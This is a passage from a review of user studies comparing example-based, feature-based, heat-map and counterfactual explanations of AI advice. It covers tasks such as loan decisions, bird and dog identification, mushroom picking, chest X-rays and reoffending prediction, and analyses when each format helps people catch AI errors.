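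The best-known comparison on text is Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), which found that people detected fake hotel reviews much better when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding feature-based explanations brought accuracy to about the same level as telling people that the AI performed very well, which suggests that the explanations worked partly as an endorsement of the AI. The later reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman supports this, since random heat maps helped almost as much as the real explanations. The AI was much better than the participants at this task, so anything that made them defer to it would have improved their accuracy. The experiment shows no advantage for similar examples, but the task was poorly suited to showing one if their main strength is exposing errors.

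### Do feature charts make people abandon right answers?

The case for examples depends partly on the claim that feature scores draw people away from judgments they had already got right. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this claim with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Of the 200, 102 saw a SHAP chart with the recommendation, 98 saw the recommendation alone, and none saw examples.

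The original model was right 98% of the time. To study how people respond to errors, the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong about half the cars, in ways people had a fair chance of noticing. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

They then filled in a survey about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how much responsibility it bore for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used the answers to estimate several routes from perceived transparency to abandoning a right answer:

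| Route | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

On this account, an AI that seems transparent helps people resist wrong advice, but people also see it as more competent and more responsible for the result, and these two perceptions outweigh the benefit. Perceived transparency had no comparable indirect effect on whether people corrected their own mistakes.

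The evidence is weakest on how the explanations affected behaviour. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the SHAP charts, but not the feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility, which they measured after all 12 decisions. Someone who had often deferred to the AI might afterwards describe it as competent to justify having done so, in which case the behaviour would have caused the reported feelings.

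In the simplest comparison, people who saw feature charts abandoned slightly more right answers than people who did not (a correlation of 0.105). Given the published averages, that correlation implies about 1.1 abandoned answers per person with charts and 0.85 without. If charts had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. The study therefore suggests how feature charts might do harm, but it provides only weak evidence that they did.

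A null result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2021) is consistent with this. The study used income and reoffending predictions, and Fok and Weld class it among the tests of feature importance. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of participants' accuracy. Feature explanations had little clear effect either way in these two studies, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants gave up more than half of their right answers when feature scores accompanied wrong advice. But Chen and colleagues had no group that saw predictions alone, so we can't tell how many of those changes the scores caused.

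### Why the results conflict

Three of the experiments compared examples with feature scores and had almost the same AI error rate, which makes their other differences easier to see.

| | Chen and colleagues | Cau and Spano | Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 288 | 286 |
| Wrong advice | 3 in 8 | 3 in 8 | 5 in 14 |
| Examples | 2 nearest neighbours | 3 nearest neighbours | 3 hand-written cases |
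| Information with each example | AI's prediction and correct answer | AI's prediction | an answer that fits the AI's advice |
| First judgment without AI | yes | no | no |
| Accuracy with examples and features | higher with examples | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The frequency of AI errors cannot explain the disagreement among these three, but it can decide which format wins elsewhere. Suppose that examples raise accuracy by g points when the AI is wrong and lower it by l points when the AI is right, compared with feature-based explanations. If the AI is right with probability p, examples lead to better decisions overall only when

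(1 − p) × g > p × l, or p < g / (g + l)

In the experiment on the fat content of food, g was 15 and l was 3, so examples would lose their advantage once the AI was right more than 83% of the time. For the biography task, the figure is 85%. Both figures depend on a small value of l that could be due to chance, and on the income task examples did better whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, a format that works better in an experiment with many AI errors may work worse with a model that rarely makes them.

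Asking people for a first judgment is not enough to give examples an advantage. Wang and Yin asked for one, and feature contributions still did best on the task people knew. A first judgment might matter in combination with other conditions, but none of these experiments compared formats both with and without one.

The participants also differed. Most of Chen and colleagues' sample had experience with machine learning and talked through their reasoning, while Cau and Spano's participants worked online and rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Experience with models and talking aloud may both help people notice warning signs in a set of similar examples, but no experiment covered here varied either one while keeping the task and explanations the same.

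No one compared different ways of choosing the examples, either. Cau and Spano rescaled the features before measuring distance, but did not weight them by how much the model relies on each. A case can then count as a close neighbour even though it differs on the one feature that decided the prediction, as with the lender's Borrower C. Users may dismiss such an example if they notice the difference, or draw the wrong lesson from it if they don't.

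The most promising explanation for why neighbours helped in one study and not the other is the information shown with each example. Suppose the lender's model rejected both Borrower A and Borrower B. To a loan officer who sees only those decisions, the two neighbours seem to confirm that the model was right to reject the new applicant. Learning that Borrower A repaid would give the officer a reason to doubt the rejection. Cau and Spano modelled their display on Chen and colleagues', but they describe only the AI's predictions for the neighbours, not the real outcomes. Participants could therefore see that the AI treated similar people differently, but not that it had been wrong about any of them. However, the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and order of decisions, so comparing them cannot show that the missing outcomes were the cause.

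## Does the answer change when the input is an image?

In the text and table experiments, examples had no general advantage over feature charts. They may help more with images, because a photograph's features are thousands of pixels, none of which means anything on its own, whereas a bar for income refers to something a loan officer already understands. People also compare pictures quickly and without training. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues in which people strongly preferred examples to heat maps when the examples looked similar to the case. But preference is a poor predictor of performance, and experiments that measured decisions on images have produced conflicting results about which format is better.

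### What a heat map leaves out

The usual feature-based explanation for an image is a heat map, which colours the areas that counted most towards the predicted label. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, takes its information from a late layer of the neural network. By then the network has reduced the photograph to a coarse grid, often seven squares by seven, and calculated how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns appears in each square. Grad-CAM gives each square the value

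heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the strength of pattern k in that square and αₖ is the average rate at which the label's score rises as pattern k gets stronger. The sum merges all the patterns, so the map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A bright patch over a bird's head could reflect the shape of the beak, the colour of the crown or the sky behind it.

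Suppose a model labels an elegant tern as a Caspian tern. A heat map will probably highlight the bird, just as it would if the label were right. Photographs of real Caspian terns at least let the viewer compare the bird with known examples.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested both kinds of explanation on 320 people recruited online. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects, while the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw 30 test photographs with the AI's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

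One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the three nearest neighbours among the training photographs that had the predicted label. The other three groups each saw a different kind of heat map. Two kinds were derived from the AI, one using Grad-CAM and the other using Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small share of pixels that gives the label its highest score. The third was a sham, made by a separate program that highlighted the most eye-catching object in the picture without reference to the AI's decision.

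The AI was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs. Half of these errors were on adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered almost invisibly to fool the model.

| Shown with the label | Accuracy on everyday objects | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
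| Confidence and sham heat map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people shown neighbours were clearly more accurate than people shown Grad-CAM or the sham, and the AI's own heat maps had no clear advantage over the sham. The result reversed on dog breeds, where people shown neighbours or Extremal Perturbation were clearly less accurate than people shown only the confidence score.

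The results for unaltered photographs show where the dog neighbours did harm:

| | Objects, label right | Objects, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 86% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 89% | 63% | 80% | 33% |

People who saw nearest neighbours (example photographs similar to the input) accepted two-thirds of the AI's wrong dog breed predictions. When the AI confuses two similar breeds, the neighbours look almost exactly like the dog in question, and few people know which details to check. But when it mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets reveal the error, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks.

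Before every question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted category and saw three random photographs of it. Even the confidence-only group therefore had examples, so the experiment measured what the closest photographs added to random ones, not the effect of having examples at all.

### The dog result at realistic error rates

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if each kind of unaltered photograph appeared as often as it does in the full collections. They compared these estimates with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the AI's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On dogs, the rule is right about 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a heat map, did worse than the rule. People who saw neighbours did slightly better, at 82.9%, even though neighbours had lowered accuracy in the experiment.

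Neighbours helped with dogs mainly by making people more likely to accept correct labels, whereas in the experiments on food and biographies, examples helped mainly when the AI was wrong. About 71% of the dog photographs are easy cases that the AI labels correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 97.5% of these labels when they saw neighbours, compared with 86.7% when they saw only the confidence score. That difference adds 0.71 × 10.8 = 7.7 percentage points to overall accuracy. The researchers sorted the remaining photographs into five groups by the AI's confidence and whether it was right, and in four of them people did worse with neighbours than with confidence alone.

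Reweighting also removes most of the difference between formats on everyday objects. The rule gets about 81% right, people shown the confidence score get 85%, and people shown neighbours or the best heat map get about 89%.

In a smaller test, 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision judged pictures of everyday objects. The six shown neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five shown Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. They made only 330 decisions in total, so the gap could be due to chance. These participants were experts on the explanation methods, so their results are weak evidence about people who are experts on what the pictures show.

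### Marking the parts that match

In Chen and colleagues' study of intuition, a neighbour could come from any class, so its correct answer sometimes differed from the AI's prediction. The neighbours shown for dog images all had the predicted label, so they could count against the prediction only by looking different from the dog in question, and the program had chosen them because they looked similar.

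In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to make such differences easier to see. They built two classifiers that take the 50 training photographs nearest to the new one and re-rank them by how well five small patches match. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the prediction. The explanation shows at most five neighbours with that label, with boxes around the matching patches, so people can judge whether one bird's wing resembles another's.

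About 60 people tested each format on photographs of 200 bird species. The AI was right about half of them.

| Explanation of the bird label | Overall accuracy | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 41.2% |
| Plain neighbours | 64.8% | 33.2% |
| Neighbours with matching patches (better version) | 69.7% | 53.5% |

Seeing plain neighbours again made people less likely to reject wrong labels. Seeing matching patches made them more likely to reject wrong labels, but they also accepted fewer of the right ones (86.0%, compared with 89.9% without an explanation).

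These groups used different classifiers, each with its own errors, so some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others. Another group provides a fairer comparison because it saw the better version's neighbours without the boxes. Its accuracy was 65.7%, so the boxes seem to have added four points. The boxes show location, as a heat map does, and appearance, as an example does. Nguyen and colleagues also suspect that some boxes made people doubtful by falling on the background instead of the bird.

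On everyday objects, the boxes made no clear difference. The group without explanations did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for the group shown plain neighbours. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but the groups again judged different photographs and errors.

The researchers also report complementary performance when the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. On everyday objects, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the AI alone, both with the better version of the patches and with no explanation, so the gain came from dividing up the work. On birds, the average gain was close to zero.

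### Neighbours from several classes

A viewer who sees five photographs of Caspian terns can judge only whether the bird looks like a Caspian tern. An elegant tern also looks like one, so the viewer accepts the wrong label. The viewer needs to judge whether the bird looks more like a Caspian tern than like any other plausible species, which requires photographs of those species too.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore took one neighbour from each of the five labels the model ranked most probable. The model's ranking is a good source of alternatives because the correct label is usually near the top of the list even when the first choice is wrong. One of their bird classifiers had the right species among its ten most probable labels 98.6% of the time.

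The 60 participants came from the researchers' own institution and had no special knowledge of birds. Thirty-three saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five probable species. Each participant judged 30 labels, drawn from 300 right and 300 wrong ones.

| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
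| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Showing the alternatives more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people rejected, but it also raised the share of right labels they rejected from 9% to 20%. With either display, people rejected wrong labels about two and a half times as often as right ones, so a rejection was no stronger a sign of an error than before. An acceptance, however, became a better sign that the label was right.

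The ten-point gain depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the formula g / (g + l) from the comparison of text and table studies, neighbours from several species lead to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. The model in this experiment was right 88.6% of the time on its full set of test photographs. If people responded to its labels as they did in the study, their accuracy would be

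one species: 0.886 × 91.0 + 0.114 × 22.3 = 83.2%

five species: 0.886 × 79.8 + 0.114 × 49.3 = 76.3%

A person who accepted every label would be right 88.6% of the time. In 1,000 photographs, the wider display would help people catch about 31 more errors, but they would also reject about 99 more correct labels. The wider display is therefore better only if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label.

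*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* summarises a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially likely to mislead people. This may be because participants treated a mismatch as a simple sign that they shouldn't trust the AI. Morrison and colleagues did not directly compare these examples with their feature-based explanations, which were written in words and may not have conveyed the same amount of information.

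The gain for people may understate how much information the neighbours contain. The researchers trained a second network to predict whether two photographs showed the same species, and used its scores to adjust the first model's confidence in each probable label. This raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% with their strongest bird classifier and from 63.0% to 74.5% with a weaker one. The second network was trained on thousands of pairs, while the participants had to work out for themselves which differences mattered.

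### Picking mushrooms

When someone plans to eat a mushroom, accepting a wrong label can do far more harm than rejecting a right one. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) gave 501 people AI advice on mushrooms and compared Grad-CAM heat maps, nearest neighbours and "concepts", which are names for visual patterns that parts of the network respond to. Nearest neighbours generally improved decisions the most. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the benefit appeared only when the AI was wrong, and heat maps had no significant effect.

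The effects varied from one mushroom to another. Every kind of explanation seemed to work best when it gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a right one. Each format's average therefore depends partly on which mushrooms the researchers chose, and a different set might have changed the size of the advantage.

The same team had earlier tested heat maps and neighbours together. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes a fictitious phone app that listed the most likely mushroom species and whether each was edible. For half of the 410 online participants, it also showed a Grad-CAM map and the nearest training photograph for each listed species, much as the bird display did later. People with these explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A general introduction to how the AI worked had no significant effect. The team then repeated the test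 at a festival, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms, and analysed data from 328 visitors. Because the app always showed maps and neighbours together, we can't tell from either experiment which of the two helped.

### Heat maps and learned prototypes

Heat maps might also help if they let people compare several classes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea as part of 19 small studies with 950 people in total. It used heat maps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a model that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, so its map shows exactly how it reached its prediction.

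They also tested two models that use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that each model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet compares a bird with ten patches for each species. ProtoTree works through a decision tree, checking at each step whether a particular patch appears in the photograph.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and decided whether to believe it. In the other, they picked the right species from four. People with heat maps or ProtoPNet compared an explanation for each species, while people with ProtoTree completed the last two steps of the tree. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

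| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four (model right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. When the model was right, comparing four Grad-CAM maps helped people find the correct species far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong, which is when people most needed help, they found the correct species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues think BagNet's maps for competing species look too similar for people to tell apart.

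Prototypes had a different problem, because the models' similarity scores did not match people's judgments of what looks alike. People's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no clear relationship with ProtoPNet's. Whole-image neighbours may have the same problem, but Kim and colleagues did not test them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the test was unfair to prototypes. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of a vague quality without seeing how strongly each patch had matched, and the patches were grouped by species, although many such models do not work that way. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The results therefore apply to the simplified displays, but a display that overwhelms people would have little practical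 use.

### Physicians reading chest X-rays

Most people don't know which details distinguish two terns, but a physician knows what a broken rib looks like. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half of the design used boxes drawn around the relevant areas of the X-ray, and the other half used a typical X-ray of the AI's proposed diagnosis for comparison. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

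| | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on advice, AI right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on advice, AI wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians made clearly better diagnoses with boxes than with the other format when the AI's advice was right. The difference was small and inconclusive when the advice was wrong, partly because there were few such cases. Physicians were also faster with boxes, and they sided with the AI more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that boxes may encourage them to accept advice without checking it. Every physician saw one of the two formats, so the experiment cannot show whether either was better than advice without an explanation.

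The benefit of boxes also depended on expertise and on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, physicians from other specialties did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The radiologists who prepared the explanations had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more classic comparison images for high-confidence advice, so the effect may come from the quality of the explanations as well as from the stated confidence.

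This result favours the feature-based format, unlike the results for mushrooms and everyday objects. One likely reason is that physicians can often recognise an abnormality but may overlook it, so showing them where to look helps them more than it helps someone looking at an unfamiliar bird. The individual cases fit this explanation. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of diagnoses were correct with boxes and 46% with a comparison image. For a collapsed right lung, 97% were correct with either format.

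The comparison image was also a weak form of example. It always showed a typical case of the diagnosis the AI had proposed, not a close neighbour of the patient's X-ray. Like the neighbours in the dog experiment, it didn't show physicians the alternatives.

Two other experiments with medical images tested explanations in words. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with heat maps, written explanations or both. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding heat maps reduced it. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026), a language model explained its advice in different formats. Listing several possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. So naming alternatives doesn't always produce the caution that people showed when they saw photographs of several bird species.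 None of these medical experiments showed doctors the most similar past X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses.

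## Do counterfactuals help people understand a model and catch its errors?

User studies give some support to the idea that counterfactuals help people understand a model and catch its errors, but most of the gains are small, and some come with more rejections of good advice. A counterfactual describes a case for which the model would have given a different answer, so it may teach people how the model works by showing where the prediction changes. It may also lead them to question the model's answer. Seeing alternatives had a similar effect on people judging bird photographs, who rejected more wrong labels when they could also see other plausible species.

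### Why an imagined alternative might help

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down instead of approving her. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, describe counterfactuals as answers to questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" The lender's bar chart compares her with an average applicant, so it doesn't answer her question.

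In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) set out a theory that people at first picture one situation when they hear a causal explanation and two when they hear a counterfactual. "Because I had extra time, I got high marks" brings to mind only the situation in which both things are true, while "If I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" brings to mind both that imagined situation and the real one, with no extra time and poor marks. In eye-tracking experiments that support the theory, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both situations, while people who heard a causal statement looked only at the picture of the facts. A user who has both situations in mind can compare them and see what made the difference.

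The theory also gives a reason to doubt that counterfactuals help, since they require people to think about two situations, which takes more effort than thinking about one. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a study in which people reflecting on an imagined bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals. People also use counterfactuals to excuse their own failures, so a counterfactual may make a poor decision sound reasonable.

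For a long time, hardly anyone tested which of these effects was stronger. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any user testing.

### Learning to predict a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues ran one of the first large tests. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard blood alcohol formula, with the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full as inputs.

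Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people. After each prediction they saw the right answer and a message that depended on their group. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the answer for 40 new people without feedback.

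| Message | Accuracy over both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was clearly more accurate than the control group, but only by about four right answers out of 80. The causal group fell in between and did not differ clearly from either. Both explanations named the decisive feature, which may account for much of the benefit. The counterfactual also included an extra fact, a value on the other side of the limit, so even a clear advantage over the causal explanation would not have shown that imagining an alternative caused the improvement.

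Participants rated counterfactuals as more satisfying and trustworthy than causal sentences, although they had not clearly learned more from the counterfactuals. The difference in ratings was much larger than the difference in accuracy.

The type of feature also mattered. Between the first and second phases, participants improved on questions about sex and stomach fullness, which have two possible values, but not on questions about weight, units or drinking time, regardless of which message they had read. Warren and colleagues suggest that people reason more easily about a few categories than about a long scale. For example, a borrower might understand "your credit score needs to go from bad to good" better than "from 3.4 to 4.6". Most programs that generate counterfactuals don't take this difference into account.

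Another reason may be how the researchers chose their cases. For every question about sex, they picked a person whose result would have flipped if the person's sex had been different. The same amount of alcohol produces a higher blood alcohol level in a woman than in a man of equal weight, so everyone over the limit in those questions must have been a woman, and everyone under it a man. By the same logic, everyone over the limit in the stomach questions had an empty stomach. The second phase also told participants which feature to consider, so anyone who had noticed these two patterns could answer all 16 sex and stomach questions correctly. No such shortcut worked for weight or drinking time. The advantage of categories may be smaller when the cases don't follow such simple patterns.

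### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne examined whether counterfactuals work differently when people know little about the subject. They reused the drink-driving app and built a second one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases had the same numbers and logic but renamed the features, so that units of alcohol became pH, for example, and stomach fullness became a technical safety rating. Any difference in results between the two apps therefore had to come from what participants already knew or believed.

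This time the explanations contained no numbers. For example, a counterfactual explanation read "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the matching causal explanation read "because she drank few units of alcohol". In each of four experiments, participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explained decisions, then answered questions about 16 new cases without help. In two experiments, they predicted the app's decision. In the other two, they imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The app was either always right or always wrong, in which case its decisions and explanations were reversed.

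| App's decisions | Task | People | Agreed with app, alcohol | Agreed with app, chemicals | Counterfactual or causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Predict the app | 177 | 66% | 56% | no clear difference |
| Right | Decide for oneself | 173 | 63% | 57% | higher with counterfactuals |
| Wrong | Predict the app | 184 | 42% | 52% | no clear difference |
| Wrong | Decide for oneself | 186 | 43% | 53% | no clear difference |

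Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 16 explained examples taught people very little about the chemicals. People in the alcohol group could draw on what they already knew. That knowledge also helped them when the app was wrong, because they agreed with it only 42% of the time and so answered correctly 58% of the time. They had seen the app get 16 cases backwards, but many still expected it to give sensible answers. They also rated its explanations much less helpful than people in the chemical group did, which suggests they noticed something was wrong.

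Counterfactuals made no clear difference to any of this. Wang and Yin also found no sign that counterfactuals improved calibrated trust in predictions of reoffending, a subject their participants felt they knew. But an app that is always wrong is unlike real products, whose occasional errors are harder to spot among right answers. Celar and Byrne also had no group without explanations, so their experiments compare two ways of wording an explanation and cannot show whether either helped.

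The exception was the experiment in which the app was right and people decided for themselves. Celar and Byrne argue that people naturally use counterfactuals to plan what they will do in future, which could explain why the benefit appeared here and not when they predicted the app's decisions. The results for safe and dangerous cases suggest a less favourable interpretation, because people who had read counterfactuals were more willing to drive or to handle the chemical in both kinds of case. They agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often than the causal group on the safe cases and about 8 points less often on the dangerous ones, where disagreeing meant choosing to drive or to handle the chemical.

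Half of the cases were safe, so overall accuracy rose by (15 − 8) / 2, or about 3.5 points. The counterfactuals did more harm than good if driving over the limit is more than twice as bad as refusing to drive when under it. Celar and Byrne offer another account of the pattern, in which an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactuals mention it in safe cases ("would have been over the limit"), and causal explanations mention it in dangerous ones.

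### Therapists and students judging stroke patients

None of these experiments had people use advice on the case they were judging. Lee and Chew (2023) studied such use in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, with seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged whether each patient had completed the movement and whether the patient had compensated by leaning or using other joints.

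For each video, participants recorded their own assessment, then saw the AI's score and could change their answer. In one condition, they also saw a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features that SHAP ranked highest, such as the range of elbow movement. In the other, they saw the same chart and also read how those features would have to change for the AI to give a different score. Everyone judged eight cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong about five of them.

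Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to work as a "cognitive forcing function", meaning something that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. The counts of final decisions fit that expectation, but they also reveal a cost:

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed less often | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
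| Right advice rejected more often | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions (29 out of 136). The overreliance rate fell by 46 percentage points, while underreliance rose by 20 points.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the formula used earlier for examples, g / (g + l), adding counterfactuals helps students make more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. For therapists, the figure is 52%, because they lost almost as much on correct advice as they gained on wrong advice. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many errors. Across the whole dataset, the model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and equals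 1 for a perfect model, was 0.93 for completing the movement and 0.79 for compensation. At that performance, therapists would probably make fewer correct decisions with counterfactuals than without them.

Other results from the same experiment cast doubt on the size of the benefit. Lee and Chew also compared participants' F1 scores (0 to 100) before and after they saw the AI's output. When the AI was wrong, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals added. Students' scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. Counterfactuals therefore reduced the loss by only 4 to 6 points, whereas the counts of final decisions imply a difference of 31 points for therapists and 56 for students. The two measures are not interchangeable, but a mismatch this large suggests that people in the counterfactual condition were already doing better before they saw any advice,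 perhaps because they had easier videos.

The counterfactual condition also gave participants more to read, and they spent 75 seconds on each decision instead of 57. Any extra text that slowed them down might have had a similar effect. Participants found the counterfactual version more frustrating and less useful, and rated their trust in it at 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated, because the AI was right on only 37.5% of the cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and the higher rating would have looked better calibrated if the AI had performed at its usual accuracy.

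### A larger test on reoffending

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared counterfactuals with feature-based explanations. The 559 online participants rated how likely 30 defendants were to commit another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's risk score, and four more saw the score with an explanation. Two of those four groups saw feature-based explanations, either a ranked list of all the features that raised or lowered the risk or only the strongest feature in each direction. The other two saw three counterfactuals, which could change any of the six features or only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

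The researchers scored each rating as

1 − (f − o)²

where f is the rating divided by 10, and o is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. A rating of 7 scores 0.91 for someone who reoffended and 0.51 for someone who did not. The AI averaged 0.80. The table also gives each group's gain, which is how much of the gap between unaided people and the AI it closed.

| Information shown | Average score | Gain |
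|---|---|---|
| AI's risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| With all features listed | 0.76 | 54% |
| With the strongest features | 0.75 | 47% |
| With varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| With restricted counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

No explanation improved people's overall performance compared with the risk score alone, and every group did worse than the AI. But when Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at defendants the AI had got wrong, people shown varied counterfactuals did better than people shown only the risk score. No other format clearly helped with these defendants. Since the group shown varied counterfactuals did no better overall, they probably did worse when the AI was right, much as the therapists did.

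People shown varied counterfactuals were also the only group whose opinion of the AI's accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy they had experienced. The full list of features had the same effect on opinions of the AI's fairness. These are two positive results among many comparisons, so one or both may be due to chance.

Participants' comments suggest how a counterfactual can work as an unreliability signal, a hint that a particular prediction may be wrong. One person treated a prediction as borderline and lowered the rating whenever the defendant was close to the age at which the AI's answer would have changed. Others ignored the counterfactuals because they involved absurd numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. One complained that they explained "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

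### Points and ranges

The counterfactuals in these studies gave a single alternative value for each feature they changed, or only a direction. A counterfactual with a single value, or point counterfactual, doesn't show what the model would predict at other values. If the lender's applicant learns that the model would have approved her at an income of $45,000, she can't be sure from this alone that it would also approve her at $50,000. It would under the lender's simple rule, but more complicated models can approve one income and reject a slightly higher one.

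With an interval counterfactual, also called a region, users can predict the model's decision in more cases. For the applicant, the region might be an income of $45,000 to $55,000, no more than one missed payment, and two to five years in the job. The lowest score in that region is 9 − 3 + 2 = 8, so the model approves everyone inside it. Users still can't tell what the model would decide outside the region. For example, it would also approve the applicant on her actual income after one more year in the job.

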